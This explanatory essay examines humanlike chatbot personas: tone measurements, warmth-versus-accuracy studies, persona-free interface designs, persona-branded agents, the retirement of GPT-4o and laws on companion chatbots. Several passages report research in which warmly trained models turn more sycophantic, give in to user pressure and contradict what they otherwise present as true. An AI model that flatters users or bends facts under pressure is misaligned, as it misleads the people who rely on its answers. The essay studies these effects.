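Here P stands for probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that GPT-2 gives "He said Hello!" a probability of 4 in a billion, "She said Hello!" 2 in a billion, and "It said Hello!" 2 in a billion. The ratio is (4 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 1.1. For a line of computer code, the three probabilities might be 0.5, 0.5 and 2 in a billion, which gives a ratio of 0.5 and a score of about −0.7. A positive score means that the text sounds more like a person than a thing, and a negative score means the opposite.

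The researchers score only the first 300 characters of each text, so a long answer's score depends on its opening, where pleasantries tend to be. Four students who knew the project labelled a sample of texts by hand, and their labels broadly matched the scores.

Answers with a more humanlike tone also scored as socially closer (a correlation of 0.87), lower in status (−0.80) and more feminine (0.47) on related GPT-2-based measures. Cheng and colleagues worry that such answers reinforce a stereotype of women as friendly subordinates. Reinforcing that stereotype would be a drawback of the persona even if it misled nobody about what a chatbot is.

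### Which answers people prefer

Cheng and colleagues applied HumT to more than 400,000 examples from five datasets of paired answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, and one is labeled as preferred. In all five datasets, the preferred answers had a less humanlike tone on average.

The differences were small. The largest was in PRISM, a collection of choices by about 1,500 people in 75 countries, where preferred answers scored about 0.04 and rejected ones about 0.08. HumT is a logarithm, so these scores correspond to ratios of about 1.04 and 1.08, making the preferred answers about 4% less humanlike. Preferences didn't differ significantly by age, gender, race or familiarity with language models. Greetings were the only PRISM topic where people leaned towards the more humanlike answer, though not significantly.

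These comparisons can't show that people rejected the tone itself. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to make some code asynchronous. One model replies, "No problem, I can help you with that!" while Claude explains how. Most people would prefer the explanation, whatever its tone. Many pairs also came from two different models, and the less capable model may have been chattier.

The researchers' second experiment avoids much of this problem by changing the tone of a single model, Llama 3 8B. For their method, DumT, they selected 500 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer also had the lower HumT score. They then trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to write the other. On 3,565 new prompts, the retrained model's answers had a significantly less humanlike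 tone than the original's.

The retrained model also did slightly better on RewardBench, which tests whether a model favours the better of two answers. Its overall score rose from 0.65 to 0.70, compared with 0.68 for a version trained on 500 random pairs. But the test partly measures tone, and scores on some parts of it rose or fell sharply. On one set of chat questions the score fell from 0.91 to 0.12, apparently because the answers counted as correct were friendlier. In one set of maths problems, "I" appeared in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model could score well just by avoiding the word.

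Cheng and colleagues recruited 492 Americans to compare the original and less humanlike answers to 500 prompts, all chosen because the two answers differed noticeably in tone. Most raters preferred the less humanlike answer for 40% of the prompts and the original for 36%, which is not a significant difference. Overall, people had little preference between the tones when the underlying model was the same. This fits the observation in Shneiderman and Muller's exchange that most users don't notice whether an interface says "I".

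People who preferred the plainer answers mainly found them more informative, or "less wordy", or thought they were more honest about what an AI is. One wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry", about an answer on how to tell a child about a death in the family. People who preferred the original answers found them friendlier and less robotic.

When Cheng and colleagues simply instructed a model to be less humanlike, it wrote stilted text that people disliked. Users who give a chatbot the same instruction may therefore get worse text than its maker could achieve through training.

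In the American sample of *CompanionSim* (2026), people found chatbots less likeable and had less trust in their competence when the chatbots reminded them that they were talking to an AI. Claims of a relationship with the user also reduced likeability and trust. Chatbot makers may do better to leave out both the reminders and the claims.

### Why people also enjoy warmth

In the four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people rated relationship-seeking chatbots 5.4 points out of 100 higher for likeability than cold ones, and also found them more engaging. Moderately warm chatbots did best. This seems to conflict with the finding that people prefer a less humanlike tone.

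This is partly because people want different things from an answer and from a conversation. Kirk and colleagues asked about enjoyment and helpfulness separately, and warmth increased only enjoyment. Someone comparing two answers side by side can see how much space each gives to information. If one uses 15 of its 60 words on pleasantries, an answer of the same length without them has a third more room for facts. In a live conversation, the user has no second answer to compare, and a joke may make the exchange more pleasant.

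How long someone has used a chatbot probably matters less. Warmth's advantage was largest in the first session, whereas it should have grown over the month if warmth appealed only to people who knew a chatbot well.

The task also matters. People who want working code have little use for sympathy, whereas Kirk and colleagues' participants had no particular task to complete. But people don't always prefer a humanlike tone when discussing personal or political subjects. The preference against it was strongest in PRISM, which has many questions about values, perhaps because people didn't want a chatbot to assert its own opinions.

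The studies also compared different amounts of warmth. Kirk and colleagues designed their coldest chatbot to be formal and distant, while most of the answers that Cheng and colleagues scored came from ordinary chatbots and differed in tone by only a few per cent. The same person can dislike both a chatbot that says "State your query" and one with what a rater called "bestie vibes".

These preferences don't show which style is better for people. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which participants preferred sycophantic models to franker ones even when the sycophantic models gave them bad advice.

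### Warmth and accuracy

If warmth also makes a chatbot less accurate, removing it would bring a benefit that users might not notice. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style and trained the models on the results. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives the rewriting instructions, which required GPT-4o to preserve every fact while validating the user's feelings and writing as if to "a trusted friend".

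The warm models then answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, their error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 when the user suggested a wrong answer. One example in the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) is the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models label it false, but a warm one called coughing "an interesting response".

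After warm training, the models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest kept their scores on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, depending on the model and the type of question. This suggests that a developer could train a model to write more plainly without making it less accurate.

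*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) challenges this account. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues trained three smaller models on a larger set of the same kind of conversations, once with the answers rewritten to be warm and once with the original answers. If warmth caused the errors, accuracy should have fallen much less with the original answers. The table shows the average loss of accuracy across the three models, in percentage points.

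| Test | Trained on original answers | Trained on warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Scores fell by about the same amount whether or not the training examples were warm. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to training on long, varied conversations and then testing on short factual questions. When they used training examples that were more like the tests, warm training lowered scores by at most 3 points on any of the three tests.

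Even with those better-matched examples, honesty fell by 9 to 23 points after warm training on MASK, a separate test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise presents as true. A version that used warmth only for emotional support did better in all three models, though it still lost some honesty in two of them. Shi and colleagues didn't train a neutral version on these examples, so they can't say how much of the loss came from warmth.

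The two papers are hard to reconcile completely. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models show that training on such conversations doesn't always reduce accuracy, but those models were larger than Shi and colleagues' and were trained on rewritten answers. Ibrahim and colleagues also let models answer in their own words, whereas two of the three tests in the table are multiple choice, which leaves a model less room to soften an unwelcome fact. Warm training therefore seems to carry a real risk, but its size depends on the model, the training examples and the test.

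Using warmth selectively may avoid some of the loss of accuracy. When Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every answer, its score on general knowledge fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm only about emotional matters, it scored higher on that test than with any other instruction they tried.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite problem, what users lose when a chatbot puts accuracy first. A simulated user pressured each of eight recent models over five messages, for instance by asking for help justifying manipulated test data. An AI judge then recorded whether the model gave in to or flattered the user, and whether it failed to respond properly to what the user had shared about themselves. The table shows the failure rates for two of the models under three sets of instructions.

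| Instruction | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6-Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6-Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Be accurate and acknowledge feelings | 24.9% | Under 2% | 8.2% | Under 1% |

The accuracy instruction greatly reduced sycophancy, but it made the models more likely to ignore or misdescribe what the user had told them. The combined instruction avoided most of that problem but left more sycophancy than the accuracy instruction did. Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted the combined instruction to do well on their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, a model can acknowledge that someone is upset without agreeing with them, and a maker who wants less sycophancy doesn't have to remove all warmth.

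### One answer, three cuts

An invented example shows what a user might lose as a maker removes more of the persona. Late one evening, a woman pastes a resignation email into a chatbot and asks for a politer version. She mentions that she has had an awful week and that her new employer hasn't sent a contract yet. The chatbot has a smiling face and a name, Robin. Three dots blink, and the reply appears a few words at a time above the new email:

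> I'm so sorry you've had such an awful week! I've made your email more polite. I don't think you should send it tonight, though, because you haven't signed a contract for the new job.

The maker first removes the presentational features: the face, the name, the typing dots and the gradual typing. The user loses very little because the words stay the same. *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* (Bhat and Long, 2025) examines six chatbots and argues that gradual typing is unnecessary. However, a model produces text piece by piece, so gradual typing lets the user start reading before the answer is finished. A progress bar could replace the dots, but the user would have to wait for the whole answer.

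Next the maker removes the first-person language:

> Here is a more polite version of your email. Don't send it tonight, because you haven't signed a contract for the new job.

The user still gets the email and the warning, but not the sympathy. The advice also sounds more certain without "I don't think", which had marked it as an opinion that might be wrong. The maker could restore the sympathy and the uncertainty without using "I", by writing "That sounds like an awful week" and "It may be safer to wait". What she loses at this stage depends on how carefully the maker rewrites the answer.

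Finally, the maker removes the expressed judgement:

> Here is a more polite version of your email.

The warning is the most serious loss, because she asked only for better wording and may not have thought about the contract. *Dehumanizing Machines* would also count this cut as making the answer less humanlike. Its participants deleted advice because it suggested that the system had opinions, and unrequested information because it suggested a process of thought. A maker who applied every edit on the list would remove the most useful sentence in the reply, even though the warning worked without an "I".

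## Interfaces that do not present the model as a person

If the chatbot stopped saying "I" and expressing sympathy, the woman with the resignation email would still be typing messages and reading replies. Some interfaces don't involve exchanging messages at all. Makers can remove the persona without loss only if people can get their work done with such an interface, or with plain language that doesn't seem to come from a character.

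### Commands inside an application

Shneiderman has praised Apple for building AI functions into its applications. On an iPhone, the woman could select her email, open a menu called Writing Tools and choose "Professional". The new wording replaces hers, and she can switch back. In the Photos app, a user circles a stranger in the background and the software paints over them. In both cases the user selects something and picks a command, and the result appears in the email or photo itself.

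A menu also gives beginners examples of what they can ask for, which is what Dan, the Google Now user who felt lost, wanted. But someone at Apple had to think of each command in advance. The chatbot warned the woman about her missing contract because she had mentioned it in passing, which a menu would not have let her do. Apple later added a box to Writing Tools where people can describe a change in their own words.

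When an interface doesn't present the model as a person, readers may still not know who is responsible for a mistake. In December 2024, Apple's software summarised a group of BBC news alerts and wrongly reported that a murder suspect had shot himself. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended its news summaries the following month. Readers could easily have mistaken the summary for the BBC's own reporting, though not for a remark by a friendly assistant. A clear label naming Apple's software as the writer would have prevented that, whatever the summary's tone.

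### Pointing at what to change

Direct manipulation, which Shneiderman defended against Maes in 1997, now works with language models too. In its September release notes, OpenAI (2026) says that people using ChatGPT on a phone can draw a sketch and then say what image they want made from it. They can also open a finished image and edit it or attach comments. This helps because places in a picture are tedious to describe. Tapping a window is faster than typing "the second window from the left on the upper floor."

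Damien Masson and colleagues tested this kind of control in *DirectGPT* (2024), an interface they built on top of ChatGPT. Users could select part of a text, a program or a drawing and apply a command to it, and the software turned these actions into written prompts for the model. They finished editing tasks 50% faster than people using ordinary ChatGPT, with half as many prompts, and their prompts were 72% shorter. Both interfaces used ChatGPT, so a more capable model can't explain the difference.

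However, the tasks suited the method because they all involved changing something already on the screen. A tenant who wants her deposit back has nothing to select until a letter exists. She might first describe her problem in words, then select the weak paragraph and make it firmer. She would need language for the first step, but neither step would require the model to have a persona.

### Adding to what the user can see

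In a 1992 talk, Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at the research centre Xerox PARC, criticised the idea of the computer as an assistant. He imagined a pilot at risk of hitting another plane. A computerised copilot could tell the pilot to turn, but Weiser preferred a cockpit that kept the pilot aware of nearby planes, so that avoiding them would be as natural as not walking into a wall.

The software researcher Geoffrey Litt revived this argument in a 2025 essay, *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs*. A HUD, or head-up display, shows flight information in the pilot's line of sight. Litt gives the example of a spellchecker, which underlines misspelt words in red. The writer can see mistakes she would have missed, and she doesn't have to give an instruction or hold a conversation about spelling. Litt had also used AI to build a display of how one of his programs was running, so that he could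 understand its behaviour himself instead of only asking a model to fix it.

A display could even deliver the warning about the contract, as a note beside the email saying that nothing from the new employer has arrived. The woman would still have to be looking at the screen, and she might ignore the note if a dozen others surrounded it. Anyone can understand a red underline, but some displays require expertise, such as Litt's view of his program, which only a programmer could use. Litt accepts that people may want to delegate routine, predictable work, and he recommends displays mainly for skilled people trying to do something exceptionally well. That use is nearly the opposite of a beginner's aid, and it fits Shneiderman's view that good tools should let people notice things for themselves.

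### Fires, parrots and a fleshy webcam

A designer could choose metaphors that make the difference between a model and a person obvious, rather than remove metaphors altogether. One end of a spectrum proposed by So and colleagues is "anti-anthropomorphism", which draws attention to the machinery. An interface might represent the model as a fire and show how much energy it was using. It might also represent the model as a data centre and show how it was analysing the user, as the existing dashboard TalkTuner does.

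"Hyper-anthropomorphism", at the other end, exaggerates an interface's resemblance to a person until it becomes uncomfortable. The approach draws on the German playwright Bertolt Brecht, who wanted audiences to think critically about a play instead of losing themselves in it. One example is Eyecam, a webcam set in silicone flesh that blinks and moves like a human eye, making it hard for users to forget they are on camera. So and colleagues also imagine a chatbot in the form of an employee who claps loudly after everything the user types, which would make a chatbot's routine praise seem hollow.

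Other designs they discuss put the model inside an object. Be the Beat is a boombox that generates music to suit someone's dancing. The Stochastic Parrot is a feathered device that sits on the user's shoulder, to suggest that the model imitates language without meaning anything by it.

These metaphors teach different things. The fire can teach the user about energy, but not what to type or when the answer might be wrong. TalkTuner is more useful for that, because a user who sees that the system has misjudged her age or education can discount advice based on the mistake. The parrot could mislead people by suggesting that a model can only repeat text it was trained on. The boombox seems the easiest to learn, but it has only one function.

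So and colleagues accept that their metaphors would make chatbots harder to use, and consider this worthwhile if people think more critically. They would introduce some at the start, but expect them to matter more as safeguards when a user is vulnerable. This reverses the usual idea of a scaffold, because the support is meant to prevent harm and might have to appear late in a relationship with a chatbot. The paper is a design proposal without a user trial, and leaves usability tests and larger behavioural studies to future work. A grotesque interface might make someone in distress pause, or they might simply find it cruel.

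### Voice interfaces that change roles

Voice interfaces are harder to make impersonal because a smart speaker has no visible folders, as a computer desktop does, and users can tell what it is only from its voice and manner. Desai, Chin and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces* that Google's guidelines encourage designers to model voice agents on familiar roles such as bank tellers, much as the bank in Atlanta did with Tillie.

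Users don't assign an interface a single role. Earlier research by Desai and Michael Twidale found that people described the same voice interface as a librarian or a search engine when they wanted information, and as a companion when they were chatting. Their comparisons also included calculators, encyclopaedias, genies and ghosts. Another study that Desai and colleagues cite found that human metaphors were not inherently better than non-human ones.

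Desai and colleagues then ran two studies. The first, with 130 participants, showed that people preferred different metaphors for giving commands, looking for information, socialising and correcting errors. The second, with 91 participants, compared a voice interface whose metaphor changed with the situation to one that was always an assistant. People liked and enjoyed the changing version more, and were more willing to adopt it. Individuals also disagreed about which metaphors they preferred, so no single set would suit everybody.

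The result counts against a single fixed persona but not against personas in general, because a system that acts as a librarian and then as a companion uses two personas instead of one. The researchers also measured trust and perceived intelligence, but do not include them among the gains they emphasise. Liking a voice interface is also different from getting more done with it. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed persona has an advantage, since people know what to expect and a sudden change of manner could confuse them.

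### How companies present their agents

All of these alternatives work best when the user is present, but agents can work for hours across someone's email, files and accounts while that person is away. The leading companies now sell these agents both with and without an elaborate character.

Coding agents have some of the plainer interfaces. Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025 as a "command line tool", which programmers use by typing instructions in a text-only window, but it also called the product an "active collaborator" and named it after its chatbot. OpenAI's Codex has a less personal name, and the company's launch announcement in May 2025 emphasised that users could check the agent's work against records of the commands and tests it had run. Both products mainly produce changed files, which a programmer can compare with the old ones line by line.

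In *Introducing Muse*, its September 2026 announcement, Meta says that talking to its personal agent "works just like messaging another person" and that there is "no learning curve". Muse can fill in forms, book travel and negotiate a bill, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. In *Extended musings on Meta Muse*, Bell (2026) describes it as a cuddly, chatty "virtual furball". He also reports a general view that it can be intrusive and extremely deferential, and that it creates work around tasks nobody had before.

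OpenAI's Dots followed three weeks later. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes them as "colorful, fuzzy characters you can name", each with its own cloud computer. OpenAI had presented delegation quite differently that April in *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), which introduces agents that teams build and share by their tasks, such as preparing reports, and by the permissions an organisation sets.

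| Agent | Name and character | Company's description | Means of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Product name | Software engineering agent | Records of commands and tests |
| Workspace agents | Introduced by task | Shared agents for teams | The organisation's permissions |
| Dots | Fuzzy character that the user names | Proactive personal assistants | Rules, approvals and a list of activity |
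| Muse | Furry character that the user can customise | Personal agent, like messaging a person | Approvals and an audit trail |

The workspace agents run on Codex, so the same underlying technology can do office work while being described plainly. The fuzzy characters are a choice about how to present an agent to the public. They also go against the expectation that humanlike presentation would fade as people got used to AI. ChatGPT became popular without a face or body, but almost four years after its launch OpenAI added a plush creature. The furry character has a name, a manner and a face that people can grow fond of, even though it doesn't look human.

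*What Meta Got Right With Muse* (Polat, 2026) makes the best case that the character helps beginners. Polat, a product designer, thinks Muse does nothing that Codex and Claude Code couldn't already do with some tinkering, but that it gave ordinary people a clear mental model of a personal helper with its own computer. One of Muse's designers has talked about making it feel more like an entity than a tool.

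However, Muse also replaced a confusing set of modes and menus with a single chat, and most of what it does is free. Either could explain its popularity without the furry, customisable avatars. Polat finds them "gimmicky and unnecessary", but other users have enjoyed them, including one who made a Muse called Mister Business out of three fluffy creatures in a trench coat.

### Instructing, questioning and holding someone responsible

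Someone who delegates work has to say what she wants, find out what happened and know who is responsible for mistakes. Language is the easiest way to give an open-ended goal. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of watching several websites for apartments that suit the user's budget and preferences. The user could type that request into a plain text box as easily as say it to a furry character.

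Limits on an agent are safer as settings than as requests in conversation. If a user asks an agent not to spend much, the model has to interpret "much", whereas software can enforce a limit of $50. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users set and a separate check before a dot acts. Meta similarly runs a second agent, the Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Some of the decisions that protect the user are therefore made outside the character she talks to.

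In *OpenAI's Dots* (2026), the journalist John Voorhees writes that his dot, which he named Puck, began with little access and asked for more as his tasks required it. The requests felt natural to him and helped him get comfortable with letting Puck do more. This resembles a supervisor needing fewer reports from an employee as confidence grows. The requests for permission are the support that shrinks with experience, while Puck's character stays the same.

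To find out what an agent has done, a user needs a record. OpenAI describes a dot that notices a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once she approves. An invented log of that job might look like this:

| Time | Action | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Found the television on sale for $300 less | User allowed price checks |
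| 09:04 | Read the shop's price-match policy | User allowed web browsing |
| 09:05 | Showed the user a draft refund request | Rule: ask before sending |
| 12:40 | Sent the request | User approved the draft |

The log can be written without an "I", and it is easier to check than a cheerful account of the morning. A conversation is a worse record. Voorhees had to scroll back through one long thread to find things Puck had given him earlier in the day, because search didn't work there. The app did, however, have a separate list of recent activity.

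A log can't answer every question. If the user wants to know why the agent chose one shop's policy over another's, she will probably ask in words. The reply could use ordinary language without a persona, such as "The receipt came from this shop." She should still check it against the log, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour is also generated text and may be wrong. Many people won't check, however. The students who used Copilot felt reassured by lists of sources they never opened, and a "complete audit trail" of the kind Meta promises could have the same effect.

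A persona helps least with responsibility. Puck can't pay for a mistaken purchase, and an apology from Puck might make it less obvious that the user should complain to OpenAI or the shop. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* also calls the agents "an extension of you", which suggests that whatever a dot does is the user's own act, while presenting the dot as a separate assistant with its own name suggests that it isn't. Neither description settles who should bear the loss if the refund request contains a false statement. Settling that would require a log that records whether the user saw the statement before she approved the request or the software added it afterwards.

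Names are useful when several agents share the work, because people have to know which one they are instructing and which one sent an email. Voorhees would like several dots, each in charge of a project. A plain label such as "Refunds" would identify an agent as well as "Puck" does, and a colleague reading the log would also know what the agent was for.

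## Business, attachment and law

OpenAI sells some of its agents as plain tools and others as fuzzy characters, so the technology doesn't dictate the choice. A company may keep a humanlike persona because it attracts customers or because existing customers have become attached to it, not only because users are inexperienced. The last premise of the argument for retiring the persona is that inexperience is the only reason it remains. If so, makers should be dropping it as people get used to chatbots.

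### How friendliness could pay

Lionel Robert makes the commercial argument bluntly, saying that users' dependence is "good for business", though he also calls it "problematic" (Hindi, 2025, in *Robert*, a University of Michigan news item). His business claim is an expert's opinion about incentives, and he gives no sales figures to support it.

A chatbot could become friendlier at several stages, even if no one at the company wants users to become dependent on it. During post-training, developers often steer the model towards answers that people prefer. Before a release, a company may test two versions on different groups of users and keep the one that more people come back to. Afterwards, customers may leave for a rival that is more pleasant to talk to, whether or not it is more useful.

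Short tests can mislead a company about what its users will want later. Suppose 52% of people who try a warm version return the following week, compared with 50% of those who try a plain one. A company with millions of users would probably choose the warm version because of this difference. But the difference might disappear by the third month, and the company would find out only if it had kept both versions running. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, people found warm chatbots more engaging, but this advantage shrank by more than half in a month.

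Users may not reward humanlike wording. When Cheng and colleagues compared pairs of written answers, the preferred ones were slightly less humanlike in tone. But people tend to prefer sycophantic answers, so training on their preferences may produce flattery more reliably than jokes or claimed feelings. A persona also doesn't guarantee that people will keep using a product. In Guingrich and Graziano's experiment, far fewer people kept chatting with Replika than kept playing word games.

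A company's pricing also affects whether it profits from users' dependence. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee and chats for three hours a day brings in no more money than one who chats for ten minutes, and costs more to serve. The company gains from the extra hours only if they keep the subscriber from cancelling or lead to a more expensive plan. A company that sells advertising or virtual gifts can earn money from each extra hour. Robert's claim is therefore more plausible for a companion app that sells gifts than for a coding assistant with a fixed price.

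### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model was known for a "complacent, people-pleasing communication style", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), and some users grew attached to it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company changed its mind within 24 hours because so many paying customers had asked for the old model. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers.

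On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o again. It explained that some subscribers had wanted the model back because they needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to a new one, and because they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI said that their feedback had since shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. A few days before the removal date, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people were trying to recreate the model.

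OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms. The company kept offering it through its API, which lets programmers use the model in their own software.

The first protest is good evidence against the idea that chatbots keep personas only because users are inexperienced. Many of the people who complained were paying for ChatGPT and knew GPT-4o well enough to miss it, so they were hardly beginners who needed a friendly introduction to chatbots. The protest is also the clearest sign that attachment can affect a company's decisions, since OpenAI decided within a day to bring GPT-4o back. But we can't tell how many subscribers would have cancelled if it hadn't.

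Some of the protest had little to do with warmth. A writer who has spent months learning how to get good story ideas from GPT-4o has to start again with a new model, even if she regards both as software. Switching tools ordinarily takes this kind of effort, as replacing the floppy-disk icon would. OpenAI mentioned both warmth and the effort of switching as reasons, but did not report how many people gave each.

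The 0.1% figure may also understate how attached people were, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for subscribers and people with free accounts could not choose it. If the figure covers all users, the share among subscribers must have been higher. With invented totals of 100 million daily users and five million subscribers, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 100,000 people, or 2% of subscribers. Even 2% is a small minority, though, so most subscribers either no longer preferred GPT-4o or did not care enough to select it.

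OpenAI replaced one humanlike chatbot with another. Like GPT-4o, GPT-5 conversed in the first person, and the company made GPT-5's successors friendlier before it withdrew GPT-4o for good. People may have moved to GPT-5.2 because it offered some of what they had missed. We therefore can't infer from this case how users would react if a company removed every humanlike feature, but the case suggests that people can be attached to one character and not to another that is just as humanlike.

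It also exposes a problem with treating the persona as a scaffold. Users who have become competent enough to do without it have also had time to become attached to it, as people rarely do to training wheels. A new user in March 2026 lost nothing when GPT-4o disappeared, while someone who had talked to it every evening for a year may have lost a good deal. If a maker expects to remove a persona eventually, it may be kinder never to give it to new users, even though the scaffold argument holds that they benefit most.

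The second removal of GPT-4o seems to have gone more smoothly for OpenAI, which did not restore the model. Users had about two weeks' notice and had already spent months with its replacements. This may have helped, but the people most likely to protest might also have left ChatGPT by then. On 11 March, less than a month after withdrawing GPT-4o, OpenAI also withdrew GPT-5.1, one of the two models it had adjusted in response to GPT-4o's admirers. Users who had become attached to GPT-5.1 would have had to start again with another model.

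### Selectable personalities and Mico

OpenAI has responded to disagreement about ChatGPT's manner by offering more choice. Shape of AI's *Personality*, a guide for designers, lists Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd among the personalities OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. Robot is the closest of these to what critics of the persona want, but OpenAI presents it as another character. By January 2026 users could also adjust warmth and enthusiasm separately.

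People will presumably choose the style they enjoy, which may not be the best one for them. A user who talks to ChatGPT for comfort every night has the least reason to select Robot. Shape of AI suggests that designers build in "attachment off-ramps", so that a chatbot becomes more neutral when someone repeatedly comes to it for comfort or approval. The persona would then fade as the user became attached, rather than as she became more skilled with chatbots. However, a lonely person might experience the change as a rejection.

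In October 2025, about 18 years after dropping Clippy from Office, Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant an optional face called Mico, an animated blob that reacts as people talk to it. Like Meta's and OpenAI's furry characters, Mico goes against the expectation that such features would fade, although customers may ignore a character after its launch.

Two months earlier, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, had argued against "Seemingly Conscious AI", his term for systems that seem like people but are not sentient. Shape of AI summarises his concern as excessive trust and one-sided emotional attachment. Suleyman also feared that people would campaign for the rights of such systems. He wanted companies to build AI that presents itself only as AI and doesn't claim to have feelings or experiences.

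Mico is compatible with that position because a smiling blob belongs to the presentation layer, and Suleyman objected mainly to claims in the language layer. His position would allow a name, a friendly tone and an animated face, but not "I missed you." This is convenient for someone selling a friendly assistant, since it condemns only part of what makes the product appealing. But companies that followed it might still give up some profit, because a companion that claims to miss its user gives her a reason to return. People may also conclude that a lively character is conscious from its manner alone, even if it never claims to be.

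### The European Union

Competition may encourage companies to keep the persona, but a law could change what they do. The main European rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It is enforceable across the bloc (Dent, 2026, *EU announces new rules on AI transparency*), even though penalties for "high-risk" AI systems are on hold (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*).

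Chatbot providers must ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context, according to Glenbrook's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) advise companies on how to comply but are not legally binding. The law firm Paul Weiss describes the legal provision as requiring transparency about AI rather than restricting it.

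Article 50 therefore doesn't ban a humanlike persona or limit it for any group of users. Under the exception for obvious cases, a company that gives a chatbot a name, a face and a sense of humour might not need a separate notice if the context makes clear that it is AI. The Act also bans some manipulative systems that cause significant harm, but saying "I" doesn't by itself break that rule.

### California

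SB 243, one of California's two laws on what it calls companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives humanlike responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts some video-game characters, smart speakers that don't form such relationships, and bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance.

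The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so a company can't avoid the law simply by calling its product an assistant if the product remembers users and can keep them company. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, think the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too.

SB 243 requires operators to give adults a clear notice that a chatbot is not human, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Operators must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI. It must also remind the minor of this and suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent certain sexual content. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. None of these rules requires a company to make its chatbot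 less humanlike for adults.

An earlier draft of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps against encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates" and against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. This rule would have addressed the commercial incentive directly, but the enacted law doesn't include it. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill, though the analysis doesn't show that their opposition caused the change.

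California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, a law on chatbot reminders, in October 2025. Hours later, he vetoed a stricter bill, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). That bill would have barred companies from offering chatbots to under-18s unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not have sexual conversations or encourage self-harm.

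On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements begin on 1 July. It replaces SB 243's special rules for minors with much more detailed ones.

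The text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, directly restricts a chatbot's language with children. Operators that allow users under 18 must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

- claiming to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human;
- expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child;
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship;
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
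- praising the child out of proportion to the context;
- suggesting that the child needs to return often;
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going.

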